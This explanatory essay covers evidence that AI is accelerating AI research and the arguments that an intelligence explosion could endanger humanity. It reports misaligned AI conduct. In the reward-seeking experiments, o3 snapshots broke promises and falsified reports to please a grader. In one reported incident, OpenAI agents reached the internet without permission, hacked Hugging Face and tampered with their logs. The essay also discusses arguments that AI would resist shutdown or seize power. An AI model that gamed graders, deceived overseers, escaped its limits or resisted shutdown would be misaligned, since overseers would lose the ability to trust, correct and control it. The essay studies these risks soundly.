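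A fair test of the scientist's part of AI research, designing experiments and drawing conclusions, would have to separate it from coding skill. For example, the same coding agent could run every model's experiments, so that no model scored well just because it codes better. A model that reached the right answer with fewer experiments would need fewer chips, and a shortage of chips may be the main obstacle to a software intelligence explosion.

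METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that they are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extends METR's earlier tests, which rate each task by how long it takes a person. In those tests, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tests, which include work that requires more judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

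These results fit Ord's suggestion that AI might improve quickly at work a computer can check and lag at work that is hard to grade. Choosing a research direction is hard to grade because it can take a long time to see that a choice was good.

AI's poor judgment about new directions slows research less when the work has a clear target. Much AI research does, such as making training code run faster or reaching the same performance with less compute. AI could make a lot of progress on those problems before its poor judgment became the main obstacle.

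### Why a share of tasks is not a speed-up

Speeding up nine-tenths of a computation can never make the whole more than ten times as fast, as in Thorstad's example, and the same arithmetic applies to research. If AI takes over a share *p* of the original working time and does it *k* times as fast, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

| Share of working time AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
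|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Anthropic's 26% is based on tasks rather than working time, and the tasks Claude does may be shorter or longer than average. Claude also saves time on the many tasks where it only collaborates, but people spend time writing instructions and checking results. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did nothing else, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast. As it is, the figure is compatible with a speed-up well above or well below 1.35.

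The last few percent of automation raise the limit on the speedup the most. If AI did 50% of the work instantly, research could go at most twice as fast. At 90% the limit is ten times, and at 99% it is a hundred. A company could therefore automate most of its work with only a moderate gain, then speed up abruptly as it automated the rest. But it could also speed up substantially long before it had automated everything. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that possibility.

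Counting code can mislead even more. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but that the real productivity gain was unclear. Thomas Kwa of METR explains why with a simple model. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, then even if coding took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects and produce only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that they are writing code they would once have skipped, for example to try out ideas that didn't seem worth a week's work. Some of those ideas will succeed, but on average they are probably less valuable than the ones engineers would have tried anyway. Not all of Kwa's colleagues accept his model.

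Speeding up researchers' work also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount, because experiments need chips. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, ten times as much labour on the same chips produces only about 2.2 times as much effective research. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and it doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with its measures of agent use. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had far more compute than in 2025.

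### How much faster has progress become?

Anthropic used a survey asking staff how much AI helps them in its February 2026 risk report, but METR judged that the answers provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to estimate such effects accurately.

METR then tried to measure the acceleration from inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence available, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though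 Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said the true speedup could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

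The estimate depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only with the internal models, which outsiders can't test.

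It is harder still to work out how much of this is due to AI, because nobody can observe the same company over the same year without its agents. METR guessed that AI caused a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled, other changes would have raised it by about a fifth on their own. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause, and METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

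Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was close to METR's, though it gave the public a different impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible given the uncertainty.

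The distinction mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says that much of it could support several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. The most important redacted material is METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been useful evidence about the returns to research, *r*. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further.

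The finding still deserves considerable weight because METR had unusual access and, according to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz also writes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But a doubling is far from an intelligence explosion.

### A feedback loop or better tools?

CSET's workshop took place in July 2025, before any of these measurements existed. Toner and colleagues report that some participants saw AI's growing role in research as the early stage of the feedback loop that Good had described, while others compared it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets, which gave people better tools for a process they still ran. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards full automation or slower progress that would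 level off much earlier.

The evidence at the time was mostly anecdotal. One researcher said that for well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Another participant had used AI tools to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models. But one study found that AI sometimes slowed programmers down.

The disagreement continued after Anthropic published its index. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that developers had for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. He thought experiments in which AI trains AI had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, read Anthropic's charts as showing research coming closer and closer to full autonomy. He said pursuing full autonomy was probably "the worst idea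 in the history of humanity".

The later data only moderately favour the feedback-loop reading. Unlike a spreadsheet, AI can take a request and work on it for three hours. It also went from leading almost none of a company's research to leading a quarter of it in half a year, which no ordinary tool has done. If METR is right about the cause, Anthropic's models are already helping it build their successors considerably faster, which would make the process a feedback loop.

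AI can speed up AI research without the feedback loop getting stronger each time round. A new tool can double the pace of work once and bring no further gains, much as a factory gains once from installing electric motors. *What Improves, Who Drives It* argues that a fixed procedure can keep producing better AI agents without itself getting any better. A run of improved models therefore doesn't prove that the ability to improve them has grown. METR measured one change of pace over about a year, which is too short a period to distinguish a one-time speedup from the start of a continuing acceleration.

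Toner and colleagues warned that new data might not resolve the dispute, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who thinks progress is limited mainly by good ideas can accept every figure from OpenAI and Anthropic and still expect progress to level off once the engineering is automated. METR found that AI showed weak judgment in its latest tests, which gives that view some support. For now, people at these companies still set the research agenda, which is the part of the job that AI does worst.

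## Why would an intelligence explosion threaten humanity?

An intelligence explosion could threaten humanity in two main ways. AI systems with goals that nobody intended might take control from people, or people might use obedient systems to do irreversible harm. Most of the philosophical debate is about AI taking control. The argument that this could happen depends on several assumptions, each of which has serious critics. The danger of people misusing AI depends less on what future AI turns out to be like, but it is harder to see why the damage would be permanent.

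### The takeover argument

One of the starkest versions of the takeover argument is *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They think a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. They also think governments could prevent the catastrophe with aggressive enough policies.

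MIRI uses the board game Go to argue that AI won't stop at the human level. Within about a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. But passing the human level isn't dangerous in itself, since Go programs play far better than any person and threaten nobody. To get from superintelligence to danger, the argument needs four more claims:

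1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Most goals give a system reason to gain resources and to resist shutdown or changes to its goals. This is instrumental convergence.
3. Training may give an AI system goals that its developers didn't intend.
4. A fast explosion would leave people too little time to notice and correct the mistake.

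A "goal" here is a result that a system reliably acts to bring about, whether or not it is conscious. In their review paper *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) advise readers to treat the arguments for catastrophic risk as aiming at plausibility rather than proof. MIRI is much more confident in the arguments.

### Can a superintelligence have any goal?

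The orthogonality thesis relies on Bostrom's idea of intelligence as skill at finding good means to an end, whatever the end is. Stuart Russell illustrates the point with chess and suicide chess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. The pieces move in much the same way in both games, and a program that is good at searching through possible moves could play either. The way the pieces move doesn't determine which result the program should aim for.

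In the journal *Ratio* in 2021, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the takeover argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. As they reconstruct it, the argument's premises are that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. The first premise seems to require general intelligence, the flexible kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. If the premises use different senses of the word, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from them.

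One of Müller and Cannon's examples is a machine whose goal is to win at Go. It might work out that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. A generally intelligent machine could also consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think a machine able to ask this question would look for rational and ethical coherence, and might not keep its original goal.

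But a system can understand a moral claim without acting on it. A con artist may be able to explain exactly why fraud is wrong. A superintelligence could likewise predict what people would find monstrous and still choose the action most likely to win the game. Bales and colleagues add that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without the self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe. If dangerous goals and general intelligence often go together in people, it isn't clear why the combination would be rare in machines.

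The argument also doesn't need the richer kind of intelligence. Bales and colleagues think the important question is whether a system is very good at tasks that help it gain power, such as developing military technology, making money on the stock market or spreading misinformation. It could be good at all of these without questioning its goal. If "intelligence" means this ability throughout, the two premises are compatible. Müller and Cannon have shown that careless versions of the argument change the meaning of "intelligence" partway through, but their objection doesn't defeat a careful version. They accept that AI might be an existential risk even if the argument they criticize is invalid.

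The orthogonality thesis implies that both dangerous and benevolent superintelligences are possible, so on its own it does little to show that a superintelligence would be dangerous. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out that the goals of real systems will depend on their developers' intentions, their training material and the limits of the technology. The thesis is mainly useful for countering the hope that any sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be good.

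### Would an AI system seek power?

Bales and colleagues illustrate instrumental convergence with a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or buy more computing power, so it has a reason to acquire money even though nobody told it to. It also has a reason to stay in operation, because it can't prove theorems if it is switched off. A few goals, such as the goal of doing nothing, don't give a system these reasons.

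Instrumental convergence can give a machine a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if it has no drive for self-preservation. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that people have this drive because evolution favoured ancestors who survived, and that machines would lack it unless someone built it in. He is probably right about that. But in Russell's well-known reply, a robot whose job is to fetch coffee can't fetch it after someone has switched it off, so a robot that plans well has a reason to prevent the shutdown. The strength of this reason depends on the robot's other goals. If obeying its owner matters more to its choices than fetching the coffee, it will allow the shutdown.

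Other critics have examined the supposedly universal subgoals one by one. Bales and colleagues report that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found some plausibly convergent and others not. Gallow's negative results depend on the assumption that an AI system's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, but training doesn't produce desires at random. Defenders of instrumental convergence face a similar problem, because a subgoal that helps with most imaginable goals may not help with the goals companies train into their systems.

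The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI system may be unable to control the goals of a better successor, which gives it a reason not to build one. A system that pursued its own goals carefully might therefore be reluctant to start an intelligence explosion, for much the same reason that people are. But it might build successors anyway if its developers told it to, or if it had worked out how to pass on its goals. Salib's argument weakens the claim that AI would seek self-improvement on its own initiative more than it weakens the case for an explosion that companies deliberately start.

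Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that useful AI systems need strong goals. In her 2022 counterarguments to the case for AI risk, she describes systems that often appear to be trying to do things but don't follow one consistent plan. The engineer Eric Drexler similarly argues that advanced AI without such goals is both possible and desirable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, thinks systems that pursue goals will be better at complicated real-world tasks, so developers will build them deliberately or produce them by accident. Companies' heavy investment in agents that complete long tasks supports Carlsmith's view, though finishing a three-day coding job doesn't require a goal that lasts beyond the job.

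A common reply to Grace is that a system with inconsistent goals would resolve the conflicts between them as it improved itself, until it consistently pursued a single aim. This assumes the system decides how it changes. If companies choose which models to keep, they might favour reliable models with modest goals. The reply is therefore much more convincing for an explosion with little human involvement than for gradual progress under commercial pressure.

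Grace also compares AI systems to people looking for romance. Ruling the world might improve someone's romantic prospects, but hardly anyone tries it, because it is difficult and unnecessary. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that every goal leads to a takeover attempt. An intelligence explosion would weaken this argument, because taking power would be easier for a system far more capable than its opponents. A takeover also wouldn't require most AI systems to seek power. If only a few did, though, the rest might help people stop them.

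### Would training produce the wrong goals?

Developers of modern AI don't write goals into a program line by line. In reinforcement learning, they let a system try a task, score its behaviour, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this training can go wrong.

Reward misspecification occurs when the score a system is trained to maximize doesn't capture what its developers want. For example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to steer in circles, collecting points indefinitely, instead of finishing the race.

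In goal misgeneralization, the score rewards the right behavior, but the system learns a goal that matches the score only in training. One system learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and picked up shields for protection. When researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept wasting time collecting shields. Brown and Young (2026) studied the same kind of failure on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in more than 100 task sequences and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features of the environment drove what the agents pursued.

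A boat going in circles is harmless, and developers can fix how it is scored once they see the problem. Grace argues that slightly wrong goals might not be catastrophic in general. AI can learn what human faces look like without leaving out the noses, so perhaps it can learn human values well enough too. The usual objection is that a powerful planner does more than imitate typical examples. It searches for whatever scores highest, which may be a strange situation where a small error in the goal matters enormously. A system that aimed to maximise reported happiness might behave well until it found a way to control the reports.

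This objection applies best to systems that pursue one goal without limit. Current models have learned a great deal about what people value, but it is unclear how reliably they act on it. In June 2026, OpenAI trained a model with a small amount of data on beneficial traits, including honesty, concern for human welfare and openness to correction. The training conversations covered realistic situations in fields such as health and law, where pressure or competing incentives made the traits harder to maintain. The company found encouraging signs that such training can improve behaviour broadly. Good behaviour may therefore generalize as well as bad behaviour does, though ordinary conversations are very different from situations in which a system could seize power.

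### Experiments on reward-seeking

A model could also learn to pursue the score that an automated grader gives its answers. Training might teach it to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that instead. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, they can't tell which it has learned by watching its behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two possibilities. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The researchers kept descriptions of AI behaviour out of the documents,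 so that the models couldn't simply imitate it. They then compared the code that the two copies wrote:

gap = rate of style X when the grader prefers X − rate of style X when users prefer X

A large positive gap means the model's code follows the grader. To check the method, the team first tried it on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations.

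The team then tested four snapshots from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later snapshots hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

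Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool it needed to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
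|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot already broke promises about 87% of the time, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. The large change came from documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. By that point in training, whether the model kept its word depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The model showed a similar pattern in a test where it could falsify regulatory reports.

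The trend was weaker or mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The trend may also not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. That was a small project by one person taking a training course. Olmo 3 also probably went through far less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results could be right.

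Researchers are now trying to explain when reward-seeking should appear. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Working out what the grader will reward can succeed almost everywhere, whereas a trick for one kind of coding problem earns reward only on that kind. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after sufficiently diverse training. If this holds for real systems, the broad training that makes AI more generally useful would also make reward-seeking more likely.

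The models in these experiments broke promises, falsified reports and changed their coding style, but they didn't try to gain lasting power. A model that sought only a high score on its current task might remain controllable as long as people controlled the scoring. Højmark and colleagues worry about situations where oversight is missing or flawed, and suggest that in an extreme case a model might try to seize the scoring process. Nobody has shown that reward-seeking develops into such a goal. The experiments do support the more limited claim that training can give a model motivations that a leading company didn't intend, and that these can be hard to detect in ordinary tests.

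### Could AI overpower people?

Grace's last main objection is that intelligence may matter less than the takeover argument assumes. In human societies, the cleverest people rarely rule. Wealth, legal rights and the cooperation of others matter more, and AI systems might continue to lack these while earning profits for their owners. People might also refuse to trust AI with important decisions.

MIRI's example of Go doesn't settle this, because a Go program starts with the same resources as its opponent, and its opponent isn't allowed to switch it off. A superintelligence in a data centre would start with no army or property and would depend on people for electricity.

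Bales and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could gain power. A system might be capable enough to acquire money, weapons or influence by itself. Many copies of a less capable system might have great power collectively if they cooperated. Or people might give AI power, such as control of military drones, because it is useful. An intelligence explosion would make all three more likely, since it would produce far more capable systems and let companies run enormous numbers of them.

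Grace's objection is therefore strongest when progress is slow and AI systems remain spread among many owners, and weaker if one company's systems make years of progress in a few months. Even then, a takeover would require influence over the physical world, and nobody knows how quickly software could gain it against determined opposition.

### Too little time to correct mistakes

People usually make a new technology safe by letting it fail on a small scale and fixing what went wrong. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why this may not work for AI that could take over. To find out directly whether a system would refuse an opportunity to seize power, its developers would have to give it a real one. If it took the opportunity, they might not get another try. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

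Carlsmith thinks there may be a way to keep AI systems from going rogue. Developers would first make sure that a system follows instructions in situations where going rogue couldn't succeed. They would then check that it isn't faking good behaviour there, and study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they could predict it with confidence. They would also need to instruct it not to go rogue. He considers every step except writing the instructions very difficult.

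The pace of an explosion would make this harder, because developers might not finish testing one generation of models before the next replaced it.

Keeping a person in charge may not help much either. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares that person to a judge deciding whether to grant bail to someone an opaque computer system has labelled high-risk. Experienced judges already tend to defer to simple systems like this, and overruling a superhuman system that argued its even more capable successor was safe would be much harder. If AI came to understand the world in ways people couldn't follow, even a well-meaning system might be unable to consult them properly, a problem the paper compares to asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey.

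AI could also speed up safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated researchers that looked for ways to reduce ten known alignment problems, including deception and flattery. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a model and measured the results. Their best methods reduced the problems significantly, worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

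This is good evidence that alignment research can speed up along with the rest of AI research. But Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing benchmarks can measure. A reward-seeking model might pass such a benchmark because it behaves well whenever someone is scoring it, so the automated researchers would help least with the failures that are hardest to detect. Conitzer also thinks fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. People would still have to complete one last alignment task themselves, which is to build the automated researcher correctly.

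Of the four claims, only the one about time depends directly on an explosion. If AI improved at an ordinary pace, people might have the years they needed to find and fix a bad goal.

### Dangers that need no hostile AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, some before anyone could leave them to an aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore reject the view that everything depends on alignment, in which people either fail to align AI and lose control forever, or succeed and let AI solve their other problems.

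One danger is that destructive technologies arrive faster than defences against them. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and weapons nobody has thought of yet. AI would also help defenders, for instance by finding new medicines, but a defence often has to reach almost everyone. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but factories would still have to make billions of doses, and health workers would have to deliver them. An explosion that began in software would speed up design long before it sped up manufacturing or delivery.

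Even a weapon that killed most of humanity wouldn't necessarily cause an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats extinction as needing its own explanation, because people live in many places and some could adapt after a disaster. The catastrophe would be existential only if efforts to stop the harm failed and humanity then died out or never recovered. An intelligence explosion might make that more likely by producing several new weapons before the world had recovered from the first. That is possible, but it is a much stronger claim than saying AI would make weapons more dangerous.

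A small group could also use AI to seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials to obey them, and coups often fail because too few do. AI systems that could do these people's work would remove that check. Alignment wouldn't prevent this, since the group would want AI that obeys it.

Whether this would be existential depends on how long the regime lasted. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the army rebelled, the economy failed or the country lost a war. AI might protect a regime against each of these. It could watch the whole population, do the work of unwilling citizens, and enforce the founder's wishes after his death. A group that controlled the only superintelligence might also have no foreign rival able to defeat it. But the regime would have to avoid every cause of collapse for a very long time, and there is no precedent for a government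 that could do that. It would also have to control the whole world, or do comparable damage to humanity's future.

An intelligence explosion could also lead to war. Suppose one country's AI research began to accelerate and a rival expected to fall permanently behind within months. The rival might attack while it still could, and the conflict might become nuclear. The rival's leaders would only have to believe that an explosion was coming, so war could start even if the acceleration would have faded by itself.

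Conitzer reports that some people at a safety event in October 2026 described starting recursive self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each country or company does better by starting, but everyone would be better off if nobody did. Others there disagreed. The description is accurate only if each side does better by starting whatever its rival does. A country that expected to lose control of its own AI would do better to hold back, so leaders' estimates of that danger could determine whether there is a race.

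A war over AI, even a nuclear one, would probably leave survivors. It would become an existential catastrophe if civilization could never recover, or if the winner used its lead to establish permanent control. In the second case, most of the existential risk would come from what the winner did after the war, so better limits on who controls advanced AI might reduce that risk even if they couldn't prevent the fighting.

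### Could AI be an existential risk without an explosion?

AI could permanently disempower humanity without any sudden acceleration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a process in which institutions increasingly hand important decisions to AI, and people gradually lose meaningful influence until they have no realistic way to get it back. People might remain alive and prosperous throughout, and no AI system would have to disobey anyone.

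Each step in handing decisions to AI could look sensible at the time. A bank lets AI approve its loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. A ministry lets AI draft the budget, and officials rarely change it because their changes usually make it worse. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to faster competitors. After fifty years, officials may still have the legal right to overrule the systems, but too few people know how to run a bank or a ministry without them.

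Economic change could weaken people's influence as well. Governments have usually needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power even where they can't vote. If AI did most of the work and fighting, rulers could more easily ignore their citizens. Elections might continue, but a government that no longer depended on its people would have less reason to respect the results.

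People can hand over decisions and still keep control of them. Few people understand the electricity grids and financial markets they rely on, but they can still regulate or replace those systems. Handing decisions to AI would become an existential threat only if people lost the right to make the final decisions, any practical alternative to the AI, and the institutions that could change the arrangement. These losses are easier to prevent if they take decades, since voters and courts have time to respond. But a gradual loss may never cause a crisis that prompts them to act, and by the time most people wanted to reverse it, the systems they would need to replace might be running the economy.

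## How likely do researchers and forecasters think it is?

Many AI researchers now think an intelligence explosion is possible, but estimates of the danger range from below 1% this century to about 50% within three years. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they answer different questions. Some estimate the chance of an explosion, others the chance of AI taking control, and others the chance of human extinction.

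### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives the fullest account of researchers' reasons. The team invited 182 researchers to an interview in August and September 2025, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The team found some of them by searching for papers using terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through workshops, personal contacts and recommendations. The sample therefore over-represents people who had already thought about the subject, and we can't use it to estimate what share of all AI researchers hold any view.

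Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field and his colleagues asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether this could feed back on itself, whether each researcher expected an intelligence explosion, and how its risks compared with other risks from AI. They didn't ask for probabilities.

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but in 16 interviews, researchers cited technical constraints as a reason to doubt explosive growth. At least 11 of the 25 must have both ranked automated research among the worst risks and expressed these doubts. The two positions are consistent, because AI that made research several times faster would strain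 governments even if growth never became explosive.

Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. There were exceptions on both sides. One professor saw no obstacle to AI doing a PhD student's job, while a PhD student doubted that language models could produce a groundbreaking idea. A researcher at a leading company expected gradual change and thought it had already begun.

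The participants explained the divide in different ways. People inside the companies said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Others replied that the companies attract believers and have investors to impress. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that a researcher who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Each group might hold its view for these reasons whether or not the view is correct, so the explanations don't help much in deciding who is right.

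The counts are approximate because Field was the only person who sorted the interviews into themes, and used Claude to classify some of the positions. The interviews also took place more than a year ago, before Claude led even 1% of Anthropic's research.

### The warning of September 2026

In a paper published on 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues write that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They add that tentative extrapolations suggest AI will handle projects lasting months by mid-2028. They are more cautious about an intelligence explosion, saying that preliminary and partly mixed evidence suggests it could happen. They mention human extinction as the most extreme possible outcome of a loss of control, but give no probability for an explosion or a catastrophe.

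The news coverage left out some of this caution. Olson (2026) wrote in the Axios article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, although he added further down that the authors consider one far from certain.

Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They start from Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research, which they give as between 1.2 and 1.9, and assume that the returns stay at that level and that nothing else slows the work. But Ho and Whitfill also calculated that a shortage of chips could push all of their estimates below 1. Chan and colleagues discuss chips separately and call the evidence mixed. They accept that software alone couldn't cause an explosion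 if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. The five-week figure therefore describes what would happen under favourable assumptions and isn't a forecast.

The paper supports the danger claim with an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from each other. The agents set up a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident is strong evidence that agents can work together to escape their limits, but weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to gain lasting power.

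Chan and colleagues also list reasons why the effects might be milder. AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time. New technologies would still need slow experiments and supply chains. AI could also speed up safety research.

Some of the authors work for companies that are pursuing what the paper warns about. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The economist Anton Korinek lists Anthropic alongside his university. The paper lists Dawn Song under the University of California, Berkeley, but she is also Meta's vice president of AI research, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). Stan adds that all the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

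In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that it would be "an act of hubris or insanity" to think that building this technology carries no risk, but he also called building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance.

A company has a reason to encourage talk of an intelligence explosion, since it makes the company's products sound powerful. But the paper also proposes that governments consider placing auditors inside the companies and limiting how fast capabilities can grow, which would be inconvenient for any company. Its company authors have also seen evidence that outsiders haven't. Their jobs are a good reason to check their claims against independent work such as METR's, but not to dismiss them. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, two of the other authors, helped develop the growth models that the paper draws on, so its conclusion is not independent confirmation of those models.

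Hinton posted about the paper on 3 October. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (董, 2026), a Chinese financial news article, reports that he said the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many leading researchers have only recently come to think it might happen soon.

### Christiano and Hinton in Toronto

Some of the highest recent estimates come from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Chivers quoted him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (September 2026) as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

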